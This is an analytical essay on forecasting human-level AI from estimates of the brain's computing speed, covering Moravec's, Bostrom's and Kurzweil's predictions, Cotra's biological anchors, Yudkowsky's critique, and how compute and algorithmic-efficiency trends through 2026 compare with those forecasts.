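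Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. He expected a "singularity", a profound transformation of human ability, in about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning for the second date. Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at 10^26 calculations per second. He expected $1,000 to buy 10^17 calculations per second in the early 2030s and 10^26 by the mid-2040s. That would take 30 doublings in little more than a decade, or one about every five months. By then, each year's new computers would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason for choosing a billion, since machines that equalled humanity's total, which he expected in the early 2030s, should already be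 disruptive.

J. Storrs Hall described a scale for the competing estimates of the brain's speed in a 2007 book and on a page for the Foresight Institute. He rated computers by the exponent of their speed, so a machine that performs 10^16 operations per second has a rating of 16. He named three levels of human-equivalent processing power after people who had defended something like them. Kurzweil's level was 16 and Moravec's was 13.5. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky insisted that existing computers were fast enough, so his level was 11, the rating of a good personal computer at the time.

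Hall expected ratings to rise by 2.5 per decade at a given price, so cheap machines would reach Kurzweil's level in the late 2020s. He expected $1,000 machines to reach Moravec's level, which was Hall's own best guess, in about 2020. Two years after the book came out, he wrote that graphics chips had improved faster than he had foreseen and a hobbyist could already afford a machine at Moravec's level. About $500 bought 2 × 10^12 operations per second, so a machine at that level, a rating of 13.5, would cost about $8,000 (16 × $500).

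In The Uncertain Future, an online forecasting tool from 2008, users estimated how much computing power simulating a human brain would take by dragging a probability curve. They could also load one of two ready-made curves. The one labelled "Kurzweil" was centred on 10^14.5, with about two-thirds of the probability within a factor of ten either way. The one labelled "Bostrom" was centred on 10^19.3, with the same share within a factor of 1,000. According to the tool, computers were already fast enough for the first figure or soon would be, but would not reach the second until around 2035, and might never reach it if hardware stopped improving.

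The labels are misleading because they present a choice between two levels of detail as a choice between two experts. Bostrom's range for human-level intelligence was 10^14 to 10^17, and the higher figure came from his later note on the Blue Brain project. Kurzweil had published both 10^14.5 and 10^19 as estimates for different purposes.

### Why they expected the software in time

Moravec argued that AI had made slow progress because its researchers had slow computers. In *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), he wrote that falling budgets had cancelled out falling prices. Researchers had ten-million-dollar machines in the 1960s and ten-thousand-dollar workstations in the late 1980s, and both ran at about 1 MIPS. Computers became 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed. After 1990 that power began to double every year,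 and programs could soon read print, recognise speech and steer cars across the country.

He also listed what robot vision could do at different computer speeds. A program needed about 1 MIPS to follow a white line, 100 to follow a road and 10,000 to pick out objects in a cluttered bin. Chess programs had also improved as computers got faster, helped by a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves they could examine. If abilities rose with speed, programmers would presumably find the software for harder tasks once they had machines fast enough to try it on.

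The economist Robin Hanson questioned this in comments published with the essay. He wrote that Moravec's examples came from fields that many AI researchers had avoided because those fields obviously needed fast computers. They had chosen problems they believed depended on how much a program knew, which faster machines might not help solve. Hanson also asked whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer or the best one. If it was the typical one, the field could have moved much faster by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the rest. If it was the best one, Moravec still had to show how fast the best machines available to AI researchers had been between 1960 and 1990.

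Moravec replied that AI had never had enough money for a real supercomputer. Giving 1 percent of AI laboratories the equipment of the other 99 percent would have multiplied their computing power by 100, equal to about seven years of progress in hardware, but it would have been politically ruinous. Some laboratories did receive the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of one for his robot program, compared with 20 from the workstation on his desk. He answered the point about knowledge by saying that most human intelligence is unconscious, and that reproducing it takes both fast computers and a great deal of stored knowledge.

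His evidence makes a good case that slow computers held AI back. It is weaker support for his forecast, because other obstacles could remain once computers are fast enough.

Bostrom relied on neuroscience, proposing to build a network with roughly the brain's initial structure and let it learn as a child does. Programmers would then need to know only the brain's learning rules and its basic layout. He thought there might be as few as two or three rules, and that the layout might be simple too, because the cortex adapts so readily. In one experiment, researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, and it became sensitive to visual features. Bostrom's "wild guess" was that neuroscientists would know enough in about 15 years, or by 2012.

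Kurzweil called fast hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and also expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts, he argued that the resolution of brain scans and the amount of data from them were doubling about every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. It points out that he never compared this progress with progress in hardware or measured how many years of progress remained. Nobody can derive a date from exponential growth in data without also knowing how much data is enough and whether understanding grows with it.

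Neuroscience advanced more slowly than Bostrom expected. In 2020, eight years after his date, researchers still had no good model of even a worm's nervous system. AI developers made progress anyway, largely with backpropagation, a method that works backwards through a network to calculate how each weight should change. Bostrom had set it aside because it is unlike anything known in the brain and seemed to work poorly in networks of more than a few thousand units.

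### What a factor of 100,000 costs in years

The two best-known estimates of the brain's computing capacity, 10^14 and 10^19, are about 17 doublings apart. Switching from the lower estimate to the higher delays the forecast date by 17 years if computing power doubles every year, or by 25 years if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom noted that a tenfold error in his upper estimate would move the date by only three to five years. Very uncertain estimates look usable under steady exponential growth because each factor of ten adds only a few years, but it adds more if growth slows.

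The actual rate has depended on which machines are counted. IBM's Blue Gene/L set a record of 280.6 × 10^12 FLOP/s in November 2005, and the Chinese machine LineShine took first place in June 2026 with 2.198 × 10^18, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Record speed therefore doubled about every 19 months. Supercomputers built for AI have improved much faster. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 of them for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* and found that the speed of the leading ones had doubled every nine months since 2019. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing for AI, finds a doubling time of seven months for the largest AI data centre since August 2024.

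Much of this growth came from spending. Pilz and colleagues found that the leading machines became 2.5 times as fast each year, but their hardware became 1.9 times as expensive, so each dollar bought only about 1.3 times as much speed as the year before.

| Trend | Time to double | Time to gain a factor of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's faster assumption | 12 months | 17 years |
| Bostrom's slower assumption | 18 months | 25 years |
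| Fastest supercomputer, 2005 to 2026 | 19 months | 26 years |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 9 months | 12 to 13 years |
| The same machines, per dollar of hardware | 30 months | 42 years |
| Largest AI data centre since August 2024 | 7 months | 10 years |

The gap therefore adds about ten years to a forecast that assumes companies will keep building larger data centres, and about four decades to one that, like Moravec's, depends on the price of a single machine falling. Companies can't raise their spending at the recent rate indefinitely, so the shortest times in the table are also the least safe to extrapolate.

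### When machines reached each speed

A date for computers passing 10^14 or 10^19 operations per second means little unless we know the precision of the arithmetic. The TOP500 ranking uses a test that solves a large set of equations with 64-bit numbers. AI programs can run faster by using 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers.

| Speed | Fastest supercomputer, 64-bit | AI cluster or supercomputer, 16-bit | Single chip, 16-bit |
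|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | June 2005 | By 2017 | 2017 |
| 10^17 | June 2018 | By 2018 | Not yet |
| 10^19 | Not yet | Between May 2022 and September 2024 | Not yet |

TOP500's *Highlights* for June 2005 lists Blue Gene/L at 1.368 × 10^14 FLOP/s, making it the first machine on the list above 10^14. By November it had doubled in size and was still the only one above that mark. eWeek's *IBM Dominates Semiannual Top 500 Supercomputer List* reported that it ran nearly three times as fast as an average human brain. The article evidently used Moravec's estimate, which it presented as fact without explanation. AI could already beat the best chess players, and in October 2005 a driverless car from Stanford finished a 132-mile desert course. But no program could hold an ordinary conversation, and Bostrom wrote that month that there seemed to have been "no dramatic breakthrough" in general AI.

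Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, passed the next threshold, 10^17 FLOP/s, in June 2018, 13 years after the previous one was passed. China's Sunway TaihuLight had fallen just short in 2016, at 93.0 × 10^15 FLOP/s, according to *State of Supercomputers around the World in 2026* (2026). With 16-bit numbers, Summit's 27,648 V100 chips could in theory exceed 10^18 FLOP/s. By then programs had beaten the best human players of Go and could label photographs about as well as people, but they seldom wrote a coherent page of text.

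No machine has reached 10^19 FLOP/s in the 64-bit test. In November 2026, all 500 computers on the list together performed 1.957 × 10^19 FLOP/s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). If the record keeps doubling every 19 months, a single machine will pass 10^19 FLOP/s around 2030.

AI clusters reached the threshold earlier by using shorter numbers. In May 2022, Google announced a cluster in Oklahoma with eight groups of 4,096 chips. AIwire (2022) lists each chip at 275 × 10^12 FLOP/s in a 16-bit format, so the cluster's total was 9 × 10^18, just under the threshold. By September 2024, xAI's Colossus had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 10^20. It is uncertain exactly when AI clusters crossed the threshold because companies often keep their clusters secret, and Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only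 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Meanwhile, chatbots had learned to write essays and working programs, though they often made mistakes.

The largest data centres now far exceed both figures for the brain. Epoch AI lists Meta's Prometheus at 760,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026. Epoch's method note, *Largest AI Data Center*, counts one H100 as 1,979 × 10^12 8-bit operations per second, so Prometheus could in theory perform 1.5 × 10^21 operations per second. That is 150 times the higher figure and 15 million times the lower one.

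Comparisons of computing speed can mislead badly when they ignore precision. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that a full group of Google's Ironwood chips, at 42.5 × 10^18 operations per second, had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the fastest supercomputer. But the Ironwood figure was for 8-bit numbers and the El Capitan figure was for 64-bit numbers. Pilz and colleagues put El Capitan at 22 percent of the speed of Colossus in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 44 × 10^18 operations per second, which is slightly faster than the Ironwood group's 8-bit speed. El Capitan's speed is therefore well below 10^19 operations per second with 64-bit numbers, but more than four times 10^19 with 16-bit numbers.

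Single chips matter most for Moravec's forecast. Nvidia's V100 reached 10^14 FLOP per second at 16 bits in 2017, but it cost about $10,000. Graphics cards for home computers have since reached the same speed for under $2,000, so he was about right on the hardware, if a 16-bit FLOP counts as one of his instructions. However, a graphics chip reaches its rated speed only when it does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once, and the general-purpose processor beside it is much slower. No chip is near 10^17 FLOP per second at 16 bits. Tom's Hardware lists Google's Ironwood chip at 4,614 × 10^12 operations per second at 8 bits, so reaching 10^17 would take 22 of them even at that lower precision.

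### What the record says about the argument

Bostrom's hardware dates were good. Computers passed 10^14 operations per second in 2005 and 10^17 in 2018, both within his ranges, and AI researchers could buy a 10^14 chip within the extra ten years he allowed. Human-level AI did not appear in 2005, which shows that a machine of that speed isn't enough by itself, though few people had claimed it was. Moravec's figure assumed very efficient programs, and nobody had such programs to run on Blue Gene/L, which belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory and was used mainly for physics.

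The claim that 10^14 is enough with the right software has therefore not been refuted. It is hard to refute because, however many programs fail, a better one might succeed. Only a program that does a person's work on a machine of that speed could confirm it, which is a reason to value the claim more as a statement about what is possible than as a forecast.

The assumption that software follows soon after hardware has held up less well. If the lower figure of 10^14 were enough and programmers needed only a few years with affordable machines, human-level AI should have appeared on single chips by the early 2020s. Developers instead built clusters thousands of times faster. If the lower figure is still right, software can lag hardware by a decade or more. A lag that long shifts the forecast date as much as several factors of ten in the estimate would.

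The large improvement in AI as clusters approached 10^19 also does not show that the brain's speed is near that figure. A data centre's chips may answer millions of users at once, or spend months training a single model that then runs on far fewer of them, so their combined speed is not the speed of one program matching one person.

This also explains why Moravec was wrong about who would pay for large machines. Pilz and colleagues estimate that the hardware of Colossus had cost $7 billion by March 2025, hundreds of times the price he thought nobody would pay to imitate one person. But a company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, so the owner of Colossus was paying for more than one imitation person. Moravec had foreseen this copying in the same essay. He expected supercomputers at the factory, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, to do the learning once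 and pass the results to every robot sold.

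## Forecasts that add the cost of training, and the record of AI systems

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil predicted when a computer would be fast enough to run a humanlike program. But someone also has to produce the program, which for a neural network means training it by adjusting billions of weights over trillions of examples. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published a forecast that combined Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed with the computation needed for training.

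### Running a model and training it

Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, shows how much the two costs differ. Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to the company's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the model has about a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which gives the cost of running the model:

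- one token: 2 × 3.2 × 10^10 = 6.4 × 10^10 FLOP
- 10 tokens per second, faster than most people read: 6.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s
- 50 tokens per second: 3.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s

Even the faster rate is only about a thirtieth of 10^14 FLOP/s, and about a three-millionth of 10^19.

This is a loose comparison with the brain, partly because the operator can run the same model at 10 tokens per second or 100, and nobody knows how many tokens correspond to a second of human thought. Many models also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The formula leaves out the work of comparing each new token with the earlier text, which grows with the text's length. The computer also has to hold all trillion parameters in memory, though it uses only about 3 percent of them at a time. Unlike a brain, Kimi K2 can't control a body, and its weights don't change as it works. Still, the calculation shows that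 a computer well below 10^14 FLOP/s can write essays and working programs at human pace.

The total compute used in training depends on the amount of text as well as the size of the model. For each token, the training program runs the model and then works out how to change the weights, which usually takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter, compared with 2 for running the model alone. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 6 × 3.2 × 10^10 × 1.55 × 10^13, or about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 10 tokens per second, the finished model would have to run for about 150,000 years to use as much. If the company had trained the same network on a tenth of the text, training would have used a tenth of the compute. The model would still run at the same speed, but its answers would be worse. A forecaster who estimates training compute from running speed therefore has to assume how much experience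 the system needs.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated when a company could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her central estimate for the brain was 10^15 FLOP/s. She assumed the model would need ten times as much, 10^16 FLOP/s, because the designs of 2020 seemed less refined than the brain's.

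Cotra measured the model's computation per "subjective second", the time in which it processes as much data as a person does in one second. People read three or four words per second, so a model that performs 1,000 times as many FLOP/s as a brain but also reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second matches the brain on this measure. She then made several guesses about the total computation needed for training, which she called biological anchors because each starts from a fact about living things.

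The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine learns about as efficiently as a child. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a newborn to a worker at peak productivity. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs 10^24 FLOP over that period. Cotra doubted that this would be enough for a machine. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, about a hundred lifetimes of reading, and the game-playing program AlphaStar was trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some grasp of faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. She therefore set the median 1,000 times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, a choice she called somewhat arbitrary. She also gave less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford, since someone would probably have trained such a model already if those amounts were enough. According to Epoch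 AI's 2022 summary, her final median was about 10^28 FLOP.

The neural-network anchors assume a network like those of 2020, scaled up to 10^16 FLOP/s. Cotra assumed about 30 FLOP per second for each parameter, which gives 3 × 10^14 parameters, about as many as the brain has synapses. Larger networks need more training examples, nearly in proportion to their size. The examples may also have to be longer for some skills. A program that predicts the next word can check its guess at once, but one that plans a research project may have to wait months to find out whether the plan was good. Cotra's term for the experience needed to tell whether a change improved the model is the "effective horizon length", and it was her largest source of uncertainty. Her method can be illustrated with one example per parameter and a horizon of 30 seconds:

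10^16 FLOP per second × 30 seconds per example × 3 × 10^14 examples = about 10^32 FLOP

The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons, about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time:

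10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP

She thought engineers could probably be more efficient than evolution. AlphaStar's entire training took about 10^23 FLOP, less than evolution used in a second by this estimate. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the earliest jellyfish-like animals.

The table gives Cotra's probability for each anchor and Epoch AI's summary of the medians.

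| Anchor | Median training total (FLOP) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome (as many parameters as the human genome has bytes) | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
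| More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

Cotra turned these totals into dates by projecting three trends. She expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, and the price of computation to halve every two and a half years. After 2025, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's annual output. From these trends, she calculated a probability of about 8 percent that a company could afford enough computation by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

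### The two brain figures as training totals

The same method gives very different training totals for brain speeds of 10^14 and 10^19. In the table, the neural-network row uses the simplified calculation above. The evolution row assumes that a worm's synapse needs as much computation as a human one, and that the human brain has 10^15 synapses and the worm about 7,500.

| Anchor | Brain at 10^14 FLOP/s | Brain at 10^15 (Cotra) | Brain at 10^19 |
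|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime | 10^23 | 10^24 | 10^28 |
| One lifetime × 1,000 | 10^26 | 10^27 | 10^31 |
| Neural network, 30-second horizon | 10^30 | 10^32 | 10^40 |
| Evolution | 10^40 | 10^41 | 10^45 |

Under the neural-network anchor, the gap of five orders of magnitude doubles to ten, because a higher brain estimate implies a larger network, which needs both more training examples and more operations for each one. Any error in the brain estimate therefore doubles, in orders of magnitude, in the anchors to which Cotra gave most of the weight.

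Companies passed the lowest total in the table years ago. AlphaStar in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020 each took roughly 10^23 FLOP to train, and Google's PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 in 2022. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26. Many took far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A run of 10^28 FLOP would be at least a hundred times larger than those, but it is now possible. Meta's Prometheus data centre could perform that many 8-bit operations in about 11 weeks at its full rated speed, or in about six months at 40 percent of that speed.

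GPT-3 could not do everything a person does, so 10^23 FLOP was not enough with the methods of 2020. The brain may be faster than 10^14 FLOP/s, or machines may need more experience than people to learn the same things. There is direct evidence that machines need more experience. By the conversion used for GPT-3, Kimi K2 was trained on about 5,000 lifetimes of text. The need for more experience could by itself explain why the lifetime anchor was too low, so the training record can't show whether the brain figure was also too low.

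A training total is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Kaplan compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first and usually largest stage of training. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had about the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on a scale of general ability that Anthropic uses. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. o1 scored higher because of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards its successes. Cotra's anchors give one total for all of training, so they can't be used to predict how much ability companies will get from each stage.

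### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an essay written as a series of mostly imaginary conversations with Moravec and later forecasters, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no calculation of this kind can predict when human-level AI will arrive. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because chips and neurons obviously use energy in very different ways. Yudkowsky thinks they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their speeds seems reasonable only because nobody knows in detail how either would turn operations into intelligence.

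Yudkowsky thinks the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could graph the first, but nobody can graph the other two. Yudkowsky compares forecasting from available computing power alone to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

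He also expected anchors to overestimate the computation needed, because researchers keep finding methods that need less. Neurons are slow, so a brain can take only about 100 steps in a row in the time it needs to recognise something, and it compensates by doing a vast number of things at once. A chip can take a billion steps in a row each second, and some tasks need far fewer operations when done in sequence.

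Holden Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) defends the model as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. It argues that training a brain-sized network by brute force is one possible route, and that by the time companies can afford it, someone will probably have taken that route or a cheaper one. Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, quotes passages in which Cotra says much the same. He would also take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, had become about as capable as an insect when it used about as much power as one, and no better measure were available. He thinks computation is a better measure.

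The bound holds only if the brute-force route works. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and expected a scaled-up GPT-3 to stop improving at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.2, so the method had not reached its limit, but OpenAI's figures for the years before that seem to support him. According to Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages of training.

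The pause has more ordinary explanations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) reports that OpenAI had about 500,000 graphics chips at the start of 2025 and that a training run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them. Researchers had also found cheaper ways to improve their models.

A comment on Karnofsky's *Reply* raises another problem for the bound. GPT-3's developers could use the huge supply of existing text, but nobody has an equally large supply of examples for many other kinds of work. Even a company that could afford enough computation might have to wait for suitable training data. Cotra's 10 percent probability for "more than any anchor predicts" doesn't cover this, because she assumed the necessary data would be available when she estimated it.

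Yudkowsky's objection is most convincing as applied to predicting what a given amount of training will produce. When OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, he remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. His 20-watt comparison is less convincing. Within a family of similar networks, more computation has improved performance fairly regularly, while supplying a chip with more power does nothing by itself. However, that regularity holds between networks and doesn't show where a brain belongs on the same scale.

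### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's median date of about 2050 now looks late, mainly because she expected algorithms to improve more slowly than they did. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) traces the error using figures that John Crox compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's measurements to check Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Forecasters combine computation and efficiency in a quantity called effective compute, which doubles if a company uses twice as many operations or if algorithms need half as many operations for the same result. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold per year. It grew 10.7-fold per year, because companies used 3.6 times as much computation each year and algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year. The forecasts had assumed that algorithms would improve by only about 30 percent per year.

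Cotra relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which Hernandez and Brown found that a 2019 network needed 44 times less training computation than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy. This meant that the requirement halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she thought progress would be faster on a single well-defined test than towards transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research found instead that efficiency improves faster on hard problems, where researchers still have many improvements to find, than on old and easy ones. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

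The forecast date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. If transformative AI takes a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, growth of 3.6-fold per year from 2020 would reach that amount in 2042, and growth of 10.7-fold per year would reach it in 2032. Cotra's date was even later because she expected growth to slow. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's version, its date moved to 2030.

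Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one badly estimated number spoiled the result. He also finds that the choice of anchors made little difference, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. His conclusion that the method was sound is premature for the part of the model that depends on the brain. The corrected date of 2030 hasn't been tested yet, and a forecast can match current opinion without being right. The retrospective checks how fast effective compute has grown, but researchers could learn how much transformative AI requires only once it arrives.

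### How growth shrinks the gap

Recent estimates of progress in algorithms are higher than the threefold rate in Crox's figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer can reach the same score with a sixth of the training computation needed a year earlier. The paper combines many tests into one scale that measures both how capable each model is and how hard each test is, which makes it possible to compare models that were never run on the same tests.

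The table shows how long it takes to close the gap between 10^14 and 10^19 at different growth rates. The last column is for the neural-network anchor, where the gap is ten orders of magnitude.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Years to gain 10^5 | Years to gain 10^10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms, as Cotra expected | 1.3-fold | 44 | 88 |
| Algorithms, Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 6.4 | 13 |
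| Computation and algorithms, as Cotra expected | 3.6-fold | 9.0 | 18 |
| Computation and algorithms, Epoch AI | 10.7-fold | 4.9 | 9.7 |
| Epoch AI's computation × Ho and colleagues' algorithms | 21.6-fold | 3.7 | 7.5 |

A disagreement that would have moved Moravec's date by decades therefore moves a forecast based on effective compute by about four to ten years. The highest rate combines two studies, but *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay on LessWrong, gives it some support by attributing perhaps 60 to 80 percent of AI progress to algorithms. On a scale where every doubling counts equally, sixfold growth in efficiency accounts for 58 percent of 21.6-fold growth, close to that range, while threefold growth accounts for only 46 percent of 10.7-fold growth.

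The same rates can place current models on Cotra's scale, which assumes the algorithms of 2020. If efficiency has improved threefold each year since then, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP with 2020 algorithms, or about 5 × 10^30 if it has improved sixfold. Both values are above Cotra's median for the lifetime anchor and below her estimate of 10^32 for the shortest neural-network horizon. Growth at the rates in the last two rows of the table would close the remaining gap in one to three years.

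With a brain speed of 10^14, the neural-network total is 10^30, which companies have either reached already or will reach in about a year. With 10^19, the total is 10^40, which would take them another 7 to 11 years. If AI matches people at nearly everything before 2030, the forecast that combines 10^19 with the neural-network anchor will have been wrong, but that wouldn't show whether the error was in the brain figure or in the assumption about training examples.

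These calculations assume that efficiency gains on existing tests also apply to abilities no model has yet, and that growth continues. Growth in computation may slow first, because it depends on construction and spending. Efficiency could improve faster if AI does more of the research.

### What current forecasts rely on

Forecasters now look mainly at how fast AI is improving and how much it speeds up its own development. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR attributed most of the increase to AI's help with research.

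According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR based its estimate on the benchmark scores of unreleased models, Anthropic's estimates of progress and interviews with Anthropic researchers. The speed of the brain is not among these inputs. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Public data show an earlier acceleration. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI ability had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before.

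Several forecasters changed their dates in response. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, which had published the scenario "AI 2027", says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Its main evidence is that AI was already speeding up one company's research. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 below 50 percent, "but not so far under 50%". He warns that small changes in the rate of acceleration can move the date a lot.

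This approach avoids much of Yudkowsky's objection because it measures AI systems directly, without comparing them with brains. But forecasters still have to choose what level of ability counts as matching people, and assume that progress on tests carries over to real work. Cotra's notion of a horizon survives in a different form at METR, where she now works. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete, judged by how long a skilled person would take. Alexander wrote in early 2026 that models could do most tasks that take people seconds, and were approaching tasks that take a day.

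An estimate of the brain's computing capacity still matters in models descended from hers, including the one that gave Crox a date of 2030. It matters less in them than it once did, because growth of 10.7-fold per year makes up for a tenfold error in the training total in about a year.

### Proofs and freelance work

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026). The same month, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index. This test gives AI systems freelance projects that ordinary professionals had completed for paying clients, and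 the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's.

Both estimates of the brain's speed treat matching a person as a single threshold, but current AI has passed it for some tasks and not for others. Differences in training probably explain much of this. A program can check a proof, so a model can practise on a huge number of problems and learn from every attempt. Finding out whether a client would accept a design or a video is much slower and less certain. Newer models can also get worse at some things as they improve at others. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in several ways.

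Successes of this kind don't prove that 10^14 FLOP/s is enough. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models, and a hard proof may take many copies of a model working for a long time. A thousand copies of Kimi K2, each writing 50 tokens per second, would perform about 3 × 10^15 FLOP/s. That equals 32 brains at 10^14 FLOP/s each, or about a three-thousandth of one brain at 10^19. If a group of that size could do a mathematician's work, the work would need far less than 10^19 FLOP/s, but it might still need more than 10^14.

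The failures are weak evidence for the higher figure. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), the best system completed only 2.5 percent of the projects. The best score rose to 41.3 percent in 13 months, while the largest data centre grew only three- or fourfold. A 100,000-fold shortage of computing speed therefore could not have been the main reason those systems failed in 2025.
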